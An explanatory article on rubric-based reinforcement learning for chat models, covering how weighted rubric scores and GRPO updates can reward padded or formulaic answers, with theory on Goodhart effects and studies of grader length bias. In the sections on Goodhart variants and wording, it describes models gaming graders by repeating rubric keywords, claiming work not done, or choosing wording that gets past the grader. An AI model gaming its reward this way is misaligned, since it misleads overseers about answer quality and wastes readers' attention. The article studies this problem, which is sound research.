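# How training chat models on grading rubrics can produce padded and stilted answers

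## How a chat model is trained on a rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains chat models on questions that have no single right answer. For each question, a person or another model writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "names the correct drug" or "tells the reader when to see a doctor". A second language model, the grader, checks an answer against each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model also learns to write padded or stilted answers depends on how the score is calculated and how training uses it.

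### Rewards with and without an answer key

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually has two stages. In instruction finetuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and each one receives a number called a reward, which is the only measure of quality the training procedure uses. The procedure adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely.

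For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an answer key or software tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to rewards of this kind, because a fixed rule is hard to cheat. But no rule can mark advice to a worried patient as right or wrong. The older method for such questions is to have people compare pairs of answers and train a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. This model needs a great many comparisons and returns a single number without reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists answer length and formatting quirks among the superficial features that reward models overfit. Researchers therefore proposed rubrics partly to reduce length bias.

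A rubric sits between the two. Its criteria are written in plain language, and the grader judges each one separately. The idea comes from school and university marking, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

### The score

Gunjal and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, write the score in a form that recurs across later work:

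$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value of $c_j$ is 1 if the grader judges that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the answer's coverage, the weighted share of the rubric that it meets. Dividing by the total weight puts a rubric of seven criteria and one of thirty on the same scale. The scoring is additive, so points from one criterion can make up for points lost on another.

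An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a fact or a warning, and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as an error. Gunjal and colleagues phrase absence criteria positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer without the fault earns the criterion's weight. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, instead gives faults negative points, which count in the numerator of the score but not the denominator.

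*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a company that sells a medical assistant, gives an example of a negative score. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant mentioned only fluids, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. The paper describes raising each answer's negative score to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes keeping it and clipping only the average over all conversations.

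### From scores to a changed model

Most of the experiments on rubric training use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, or a close relative of it. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues use 16.
2. The grader scores each answer against the rubric.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
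4. An update to the model makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The slightly changed model then answers new prompts, and the process repeats for a few hundred rounds in a typical small experiment. Older algorithms needed a second network to predict how well an answer should do, but GRPO uses the group average instead. A KL penalty usually limits how far the model changes. It subtracts more from the reward the further the trained model's word probabilities move from those of a reference copy, normally the starting model (the chat model before rubric training).

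Take an invented case. Someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a cold, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that most adults can take ibuprofen for the aches and fever of a cold | 5 | met | met |
| Warns that some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen | 3 | met | met |
| Advises reading the label | 1 | not met | met |
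| Advises seeing a professional if symptoms persist | 1 | not met | met |
| **Score** | 10 | **0.8** | **1.0** |

The short answer might read: "Yes, most adults can, and it eases the aches and fever. Check that your cold remedy doesn't already contain ibuprofen, so that you don't take a double dose." The longer one repeats this and adds: "Always read the label before taking any medicine. If your symptoms persist or worsen, consult a healthcare professional." Those 18 extra words raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0, and the rubric deducts no points for them.

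Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, twelve are like the short one and four are like the longer one. The average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. After step 3, each longer answer scores about +1.7 and each short answer about −0.6, so the update favours the cautions and discourages a serviceable short reply. Cutting the weight of the two cautions to a tenth of its value would not change these scores, because dividing by the standard deviation scales a small gap up to the same size as a large one. (In a real group, some answers would also fail the heavy criteria, and those failures would then largely determine the standard deviation.) The basic form of GRPO also applies the same push to the whole answer, rather than singling out the sentence that earned the points.

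### Two outcomes to keep apart

Padding is text that adds length without adding anything the reader needs, so whether the two cautions are padding depends on the reader. They probably are for a healthy adult who has taken ibuprofen for twenty years. For someone who takes other medicines, though, the line about the label may be the most useful one in the answer. Somebody therefore has to judge what the question called for, because length alone can't establish padding.

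Stilted phrasing, a separate outcome from padding, is wording that readers find formulaic or unnatural, such as stock openings, a repeated sentence template, or praise of the answer inside the answer. The short ibuprofen reply would become stilted if it opened with "Great question! Here is a clear and comprehensive overview", but it would still score 0.8 under the rubric above. Training might produce padding without stilted phrasing, or the reverse, and fixing one may not fix the other.

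### From a constitution to a checklist

Models were trained on written criteria before the field used the word "rubric." *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, a model gives feedback on answers using a fixed list of principles. Rule Based Rewards followed in 2024 and put written rules directly into the reward for safety training. Both methods apply general standards across many prompts. The next step was to write a new list for every prompt.

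OpenAI released HealthBench, a rubric-based test for health conversations, in May 2025. It developed the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, HTN reported in *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The test has 5,000 conversations and, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and falls under accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. OpenAI sorts the conversations into seven themes. One of them, response depth, concerns answers that are too brief or too wordy, so the designers did consider verbosity. Researchers soon used the test for training as well. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for example, describes training on 2,000 of the conversations, with OpenAI's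 GPT-4.1 as the grader.

Two papers from July 2025 argued for using rubrics as a reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. As a baseline, they trained the same model with a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric version achieved relative gains over this baseline of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and up to 31% on HealthBench. In a further experiment with prompts from HealthBench, the model trained with the rubric-free grader scored 23.9% and the one trained with the rubric grader scored 35.9%.

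The result needs some qualification. In the winning version, the grader reads the whole weighted list and returns one overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula above. The advantage was also much smaller over a rubric-free grader that was given a reference answer (31.7% in the HealthBench experiment). And one model, gpt-4o-mini, both supplied the training rewards and marked the main HealthBench comparison, so any bias it has toward a certain kind of answer could raise both the rewards and the final marks. The baseline run used the same grader, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because only the rubric run trained on rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to grader bias, because extra material earns nothing on a multiple-choice question.

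The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), applies reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF) to everyday requests. A large model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions that real users had sent to chatbots. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced two answers to each instruction, and the large model scored both from 0 to 100 on every item. Small programs helped score items that code can verify. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and trained the model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse. The method does not use GRPO or sample new answers as the model changes.

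RLCF was the only method compared that improved on the starting model in all five tests. The share of FollowBench prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and its InFoBench score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to general requests with GPT-4's, its win rate rose from 51.3% to 54.6%. Training with a leading reward model worked better than checklists on general requests, and far better on the AlpacaEval test, but it made the model worse at obeying explicit constraints.

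The evidence is mixed on whether longer answers explain those gains. Correcting for length shrinks the improvement on AlpacaEval from 2.7 points to 0.9, but correcting for style increases the improvement on Arena-Hard from 3.3 points to 5.6. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. Their results therefore come from checklists that included a rule against padding.

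### Who writes the rubrics

Expert-written rubrics remain the standard for tests. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that human rubrics written for one query separate good answers from bad ones more reliably than broader human rubrics do. But experts are expensive, and training needs tens of thousands of rubrics, so models write most of them. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics if the model could see a reference answer. Training on these rubrics gave a score of 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer.

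The largest such effort among the works here is RubricHub, a set of about 110,000 questions with rubrics in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages for making the rubrics. First, a model drafts criteria using an example answer. Next, drafts from several models are merged into one list. Finally, a model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional, but removes none. In medicine and writing, the rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. A 14-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues finetuned and then trained on these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 they list for GPT-5, a far larger system. The higher score could reflect better medical answers, a closer fit to the way HealthBench awards points, or both, and the score alone doesn't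 show which.

Gunjal and colleagues instruct the rubric-writing model to produce 7 to 20 criteria per question. Concision is an optional criterion, for use "if brevity is valued", and optional criteria get a weight of 1 or 2 out of 5. The model lists common mistakes as "pitfalls" with negative weights, but each pitfall has to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the first of these penalises an omission. The researchers' published medical example, about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, has seven criteria. None concerns length, and the one pitfall takes a point off an answer that leaves out the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast.

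## Why a rubric reward can favour longer answers

Under the sodium bicarbonate rubric, an answer can lose points for leaving something out but not for being long. This imbalance in scoring is enough to argue, in theory, that rubric training will lengthen answers. Older results from statistics, economics and machine learning suggest how far the lengthening could go.

### Extra sentences that cost nothing

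Take any answer and add one sentence. Write $\Delta p_j$ for the change in the probability that the grader marks criterion $j$ as met. With the weighted score from the previous section, the expected score changes by

$$\Delta r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\Delta p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Adding a sentence can't lower the expected score unless it makes the answer fail a criterion it would otherwise have met. The sentence may do this by contradicting correct advice earlier in the answer, making an error that a criterion requires the answer to avoid, or obscuring the main point so much that the grader misses it. A true, safe and loosely relevant sentence, such as a reminder to read the label, probably won't cause such a failure.

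The pressure towards longer answers comes from sentences that earn points some of the time. A sentence that never earns a point leaves the score unchanged, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. The model normally sees the prompt but not the rubric, so it cannot tell which extra sentences will earn points. Suppose a line about persistent symptoms meets a criterion in one medical rubric out of ten, and that criterion carries a tenth of the weight. Adding the line to every medical answer then raises the average score by 0.01, even though it earns nothing nine times out of ten. Exam candidates write down everything they know for the same reason when wrong answers lose no marks.

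The instructions for writing rubrics can encourage longer answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) publish the prompt they used to have GPT-4.1 write criteria. They told the model to identify every element of a "perfect response", including supporting details, and to write a separate criterion for each. Weights run from 1 to 3, with the lowest reserved for cases where the "user would not be bothered at all" by a failure. A rubric written this way can therefore award points for material that the user wouldn't miss.

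The same prompt tells the model to split compound criteria. In its example, identifying George Washington as the first US president and mentioning that he served two terms become separate criteria. If the question were only who the first president was, and the two criteria had equal weight, the reply "George Washington" would score 0.5. A sensible rubric writer would leave out the second criterion for that question, and the prompt warns against lists in which every item has the form "the response mentions A". But the prompt contains no instruction to penalise unrequested material.

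### Easy points come first

The weight of each criterion in Zhang and colleagues' prompt depends on how much the user would care about it and how far the answer's correctness depends on it, but not on how hard it is to meet. Under additive scoring, two criteria of equal weight therefore add the same amount to the score, even if one can be met in six words and the other requires medical reasoning.

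A rubric might give one point for advising the reader to check the label and one for working out the right dose for a small child. Suppose the starting model gives the label advice in a quarter of its answers and the right dose in 2%. In a group of 16 answers, four on average will mention the label. In about 72% of groups ($0.98^{16}$), none will get the dose right. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that turns up in the sample, so in most rounds it will reinforce the label advice but not the correct dose, and the label advice will spread through the model's answers first.

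This claim concerns the order of learning, and the balance may change later. Once every answer mentions the label, the label criterion no longer separates good answers from bad, and any remaining differences in score come from the dose. Longer training may then improve the medical content. The label advice should remain, however, because an answer without it would again score below the group average.

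### Small gains and full-sized updates

GRPO's standardisation magnifies small differences in score, as the ibuprofen example showed. If four answers score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, and the last is longer because it has the extra sentences, that answer gets an advantage (its standardised score) of about +1.73. Each of the others gets about −0.58. If the software computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ instead of $n$, the figures are +1.5 and −0.5.

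The ibuprofen group of 16 produced the same numbers as this group of four because the longer answers made up a quarter of both. More generally, suppose that a share $p$ of the answers contains an extra worth $\delta$ points and that the answers otherwise tie. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{long}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{short}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The gain $\delta$ cancels out, so the advantage depends only on how rare the extra is. If only one answer in 16 contains it, that answer's advantage is about +3.9.

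The cancellation depends on the answers' scores being otherwise tied. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a group contain an extra worth 0.02. The gap between longer and shorter answers is 2.3 standard deviations if the scores are otherwise tied, but falls to about 0.1 if unrelated criteria already spread them with a standard deviation of 0.2. Trivial extras therefore matter most on prompts where the model's answers are otherwise equally good. Such prompts should become more common as training succeeds, so this part of the pressure towards longer answers may grow late in a run.

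The KL penalty pushes the other way. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for training that maximises the raw score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and that runs to its optimum:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_r$ the trained one. Training multiplies the odds of a longer answer against a shorter one by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose a quarter of the starting model's answers are long, and long answers earn 0.2 more reward than short ones. Training then raises the long share to 29% with $\beta=1$ and to 71% with $\beta=0.1$. If long answers earn no extra reward, the share stays at a quarter. GRPO's standardisation changes the exact figures, but the calculation shows how much the share of long answers can depend on $\beta$.

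### When the score becomes the target

Rewarding an answer for including the label advice when the reader doesn't need it is a small case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used for it to collapse. They distinguish four variants, each with its own simple model. The right-hand column applies the variants to rubrics.

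| Variant | Assumption | Possible form in rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure equals the goal plus random noise | The top answer in a group owes part of its lead to lucky grading errors |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extremes | Fuller answers are better among typical replies, but not among replies five times as long |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what linked it to the goal | Well-informed answers mention many facts, but adding facts to a confused answer doesn't make it well informed |
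| Adversarial | Another agent, with a different goal, acts on the measure | A capable model chooses wording that gets past the grader |

Manheim and Garrabrant show that no inexact measure escapes the regressional variant. It is also the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out its size for a normally distributed goal $X$ and independent noise $Z$ that is either normal or confined to a small range. For each extra point of measured score, true quality rises on average by about

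$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise makes up a quarter of the total variance, each point gained on the measure brings three quarters of a point of real improvement. Under these assumptions, optimising the measure is wasteful but never makes answers worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimising a measure depends on how often it differs greatly from the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless and strong when it does harm, and they find that a Goodhart effect is more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long-tailed distribution. Rubric training would be at risk if the model could find answers whose scores far exceed their quality. An obvious candidate is a three-page reply to a one-line question, if the reply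 meets every criterion.

Gao and colleagues observed an actual decline, some years before rubric rewards became common. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the small ones. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results:

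$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the large model's score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far training has moved the model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and further training then lowers true quality. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the quality reached at a given distance and worked much like stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

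Regressional noise alone can't produce a peak, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, which they illustrate with length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. In separate experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. However, the curves don't measure length, and the "true" score in the experiment is only another model's rating.

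*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve to methods that train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training changed the balance between quality and distance from the starting model, but did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse. Length is therefore one symptom of over-optimisation, and correcting for it can leave other problems unsolved.

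The reward models in these studies had to infer what people like from comparisons. A rubric states its criteria, so there is less to infer. The greater danger with a rubric is that it omits something the reader wants.

### What the rubric leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model of incomplete lists in which a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A machine optimises a score based on only $J$ of them, where $J<L$. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, gaining more of one attribute requires giving up some of another. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will have fallen to its lowest possible value. This is because if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by trading a little of it for more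 of a listed attribute, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because even the lowest value of a missing attribute may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily worse off. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. Diminishing returns can meet the first condition, since each further gain in a listed attribute is then worth less than the last.

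Brevity fits the description of a missing attribute well, because an answer with no wasted words can't cover more points without getting longer. By the first theorem, a rubric that lists facts and warnings but not brevity should push answers towards the longest length the training set-up allows.

However, the theorems require a score that always rises with more of a listed attribute, and a rubric score stops at 1. Once an answer has met every criterion, further additions earn nothing. The model isn't given the rubric, so it can't stop exactly at that point, but a rubric about the common cold can contain only so many plausible criteria. The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation, while many rubric experiments stop after a few hundred rounds. Length is therefore more likely to rise and then level off than to grow without limit.

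Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the machine can hold every attribute missing from the score at its current value, a suitably chosen score will rise only when the person benefits. Alternatively, the person can revise the score at intervals to cover whichever attributes matter most at the time. This also guarantees improvement, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. In rubric training, the first remedy would mean keeping answers at their original length. The second would mean adding a criterion for concision when answers start to grow, which requires someone to watch for the growth.

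Economists have studied a similar problem in setting pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The burden on the worker depends on the total attention given, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, the case for rewarding any one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and a fixed wage can be best even when some tasks can be measured well.

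Coverage corresponds to the easily measured task, since a grader can check whether an answer mentions a drug more easily than whether the mention was worth the reader's time. Under the economic model, the reward for coverage should therefore be weaker wherever nobody can score concision reliably. Employers can also restrict behaviour that they can't directly reward or penalise, as a word limit could do for answers. Or they can split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Similarly, one chat model might gather the relevant facts and a second, which was never rewarded for coverage, might write the reply.

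The comparison has a weak point. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker has limited attention, so doing more of one task means doing less of another. A model can add another paragraph with almost no loss of score, but the reader needs more attention to read it. If anything, this makes the problem worse than in the workplace, because fatigue doesn't limit how much the model writes.

### Errors among the best answers

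The theory in *Chasing the Tail* shows which scoring errors do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues suppose that a function $f$ turns the true quality of an answer into the score that training uses. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that $f$ may shuffle the answers but leaves the overall spread of scores the same. Under these assumptions, errors in $f$ have no effect on how far the model moves from its starting point. They do affect how good it becomes. Its expected quality, which here equals its win rate against the starting model, is a weighted average over scores:

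$$Q=\int_0^1 q(s)\,\omega(s)\,ds,\qquad \omega(s)=\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

Here $s$ is a score, $q(s)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive it, and $\omega(s)$ is their weight in the average. The weight grows exponentially with the score, so high-scoring answers have far more influence than low-scoring ones. The top tenth of scores carries 21% of the total weight when the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.5, and 63% when it is 0.1.

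The researchers computed win rates for several kinds of scoring error. When the score reversed the order of only the best answers, performance looked acceptable after a little training and then collapsed. When the score ranked the top 10% correctly and the rest incorrectly, the win rate came close to the best achievable after moderate training.

Padding causes errors when a rubric ranks good answers against each other. Both ibuprofen answers in the previous section are good because they contain the advice and the important warning, and they differ only in the two cautions. For a reader who finds the cautions tiresome, the rubric ranks the two answers in the wrong order. A rubric that often makes this mistake can train the model badly even if it catches every dangerous answer.

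The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always receive the same score. If a grader makes the error of preferring the longer one, this assumption fails and the formula no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rubrics in practice, using GPT-4.1 to write the criteria and judge final quality, and a smaller model to grade answers during training. They measured how often the answer with the higher rubric score in a pair was also the one GPT-4.1 preferred, counting ties as errors. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. In long training runs on health and finance questions, the win rates and benchmark scores of models trained with these rubrics peaked early and then declined.

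To improve the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare two excellent answers and write criteria that distinguished them. Repeating this with varied answers raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9% and delayed the decline. In health, the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of itself rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. The gains are substantial, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, and the declines alone don't show that length was the cause.

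The refinement may also preserve the incentive to add material. A language model sorted the changes to the health rubrics into types. The largest category, at 16.7%, was requiring explicit statements, justifications or declarations, while communication quality or tone accounted for 0.5%. In one published example, the new criterion requires the answer to mention urgent imaging for a patient with serious symptoms. An answer with this useful content may well deserve to win. But this is another criterion that checks whether content is present, so a model trained on it is still not penalised for adding more.

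### Writing to the rubric at school

Teachers raised similar concerns about pupils long before chat models existed. Mabry's *Writing to the Rubric* (1999) examined standardised writing tests, which make scoring more reliable and schools easier to compare. Kohn's *The Trouble with Rubrics* reports her argument that scoring guides also become "agents of control" over what schools teach and value. Classrooms come to favour spelling and organisation because markers agree about them more easily than about subtler qualities. Kohn adds that Mabry cites research in which following the rubric tended to raise scores but produced "vacuous" writing.

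Newkirk (2000), in an opinion piece for *Education Week*, likewise complained that state testing was leading teachers to adopt mechanical instruction based on prompts and rubrics. He thought this instruction bypassed the act of writing and a reader's human response to the result.

Mabry's point about agreement is the multitask problem in another setting, since what markers can score consistently displaces what they can't. Her account gives some reason to expect thin writing when people optimise for a rubric, but Kohn reports the finding about vacuous essays second-hand and without figures, and Newkirk offers an argument rather than data. Pupils can also read the rubric and aim at its exact wording, whereas a model has to learn from thousands of scores what rubrics tend to contain. Pupils' essays are therefore better evidence of narrow compliance than of the habit of including everything that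 might earn credit.

### Wording and the size of the effect

Rewarding coverage encourages extra content, but it doesn't directly encourage stock phrases such as "Great question!", which meets none of the ibuprofen criteria. Such phrases could still spread by accident, because basic GRPO reinforces a whole answer. An opening such as "Here is a comprehensive overview" will become more common if it happens to appear in answers that also cover more criteria.

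A grader might also accept a claim that work was done in place of the work itself. Shan and Shao describe answers that repeat the rubric's keywords, such as by saying they have ensured safety, without doing the reasoning behind the claim. They list this "surface pattern matching" beside "verbosity exploitation", in which a model pursues completeness by writing long answers with little substance. They present both as their synthesis of earlier work, not as established findings. Neither is enough to predict a particular phrase, which would depend on the starting model's habits and on what the grader accepts.

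Theory also cannot give the size of the effect in advance. It depends on how much of the rubric's weight easy additions can earn, how often the starting model already writes them, how often its answers score the same on everything else, and how strongly the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one. Even the direction is uncertain for a model that starts out wordy, because it can meet more criteria without writing a longer answer by replacing sentences that meet none.

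## Whether graders give longer answers higher scores

The longer ibuprofen answer scores higher because it meets two more criteria, so rubrics could in theory encourage padding even with an unbiased grader. But a grader might also favour length itself, for instance by accepting vague dosage advice because it appears in a thorough-looking six-paragraph reply. Researchers call this length bias or verbosity bias.

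Longer answers can score higher because they cover more of the rubric or because the grader is biased toward length. These causes need different fixes, since a better grader would reduce length bias but would still award the points that the rubric offers for extra material. Several studies from 2026 measured the link between length and score without training a model on the scores, and they disagree about its cause.

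### Exam answers marked against an official key

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a strong link between answer length and score, and argued that length bias doesn't explain it. The test used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from three Taiwanese national examinations. Ten questions called for short answers, ten for essays and four for drawings, which the models described in words. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers.

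The same six configurations then acted as graders. Each marked every set of answers three times, along with an empty set and a set of official answers, for 3,456 verdicts in all. The empty set always received zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of +0.60 to +0.74 for every grader. The pattern did not hold between writers. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet they earned 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long. Lin concludes that an answer covering more of the rubric tends to be both longer and better, and that the graders rewarded the coverage.

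The comparison across writers is limited evidence because it involves only two models. If Luna wrote better answers and the graders gave Sonnet's a bonus for length, the averages could still be equal. No human marked the answers, so this remains possible. Most answers also scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a bonus.

The average lengths also combine essays and short answers. The six models' essay scores differed by at most 0.04, however much guidance the graders had. If most of the difference in length came from the essays, equal averages would be weak evidence about the questions where scores did vary. The narrow spread in essay scores also means that either the models wrote equally well or the graders couldn't tell good prose from bad.

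Lin also removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing both raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. It also cut reliability, the share of score variance that reflects real differences between answers, from 0.888 to 0.628. In rubric training, the grader often has criteria but no official answer, and this experiment didn't test that combination separately. Graders with an official answer may be less influenced by length than graders without one.

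### Asking the same model for more detail

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied answer length in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Physicians wrote the criteria for the Chinese-language test and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. The researchers gave two models 284 short clinical scenarios and 122 real laboratory reports. Each model answered every item three times, once when asked to be concise but complete, once with a plain request, and once when asked for detail.

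The instructions lengthened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer from about 505 characters to 1,905, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 824 to 2,519. Scores, which range from 0 to 1, also rose. The table gives the increase in score for each additional 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Short clinical scenarios | Real laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
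| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

The average increase in score is 0.058 per 1,000 characters. At that rate, DeepSeek's extra 1,400 characters would add about 0.08 to its score. On the short scenarios, the models ranked second, third and fourth in the full benchmark scored within 0.011 of each other, so a difference in verbosity could easily determine their order.

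This design removes a major confound in Lin's comparison, because the same model answers the same question at each length, but it doesn't separate coverage from length bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. Many of their criteria require the answer to name a supporting source, which the plain prompt didn't request. A model asked for detail may simply have cited more guidelines.

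Two facts about the scoring make pure length bias a less likely explanation. An answer scored zero if it contained any of the serious safety errors listed for that question, so adding text could lower a score as well as raise it. The grader also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, on 1,296 judgements about 159 of the laboratory items. But all of those answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the grader could still have been somewhat lenient towards the longest ones despite good overall agreement.

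### Broad criteria and longer answers

The largest effect comes from a study of whether graders rate their own answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. With authorship hidden, each model then graded all eight answers to every question for accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

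An answer twice as long as another tended to score 0.59 higher on the rubric and rank 1.31 places higher. The analysis compared answers to the same question that were scored by the same grader, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. The ranking advantage was about as large as the one graders gave their own answers, which they placed 1.22 places higher on average than other graders did.

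The rank figure is easier to interpret than the score, because the researchers don't state the unit of the 0.59, though they use a scale from 0 to 5 elsewhere. In simulated consultations with 200 patients, the effect was larger, rising from 1.66 places after two turns of conversation to 3.00 after six.

These figures are observational. A model may write more on the questions it knows most about, in which case knowledge would raise both length and score. Completeness is also one of the five criteria, so a fair grader should often prefer the fuller answer. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether the graders rewarded added detail, wordiness or both. Physicians had not finished checking the grades.

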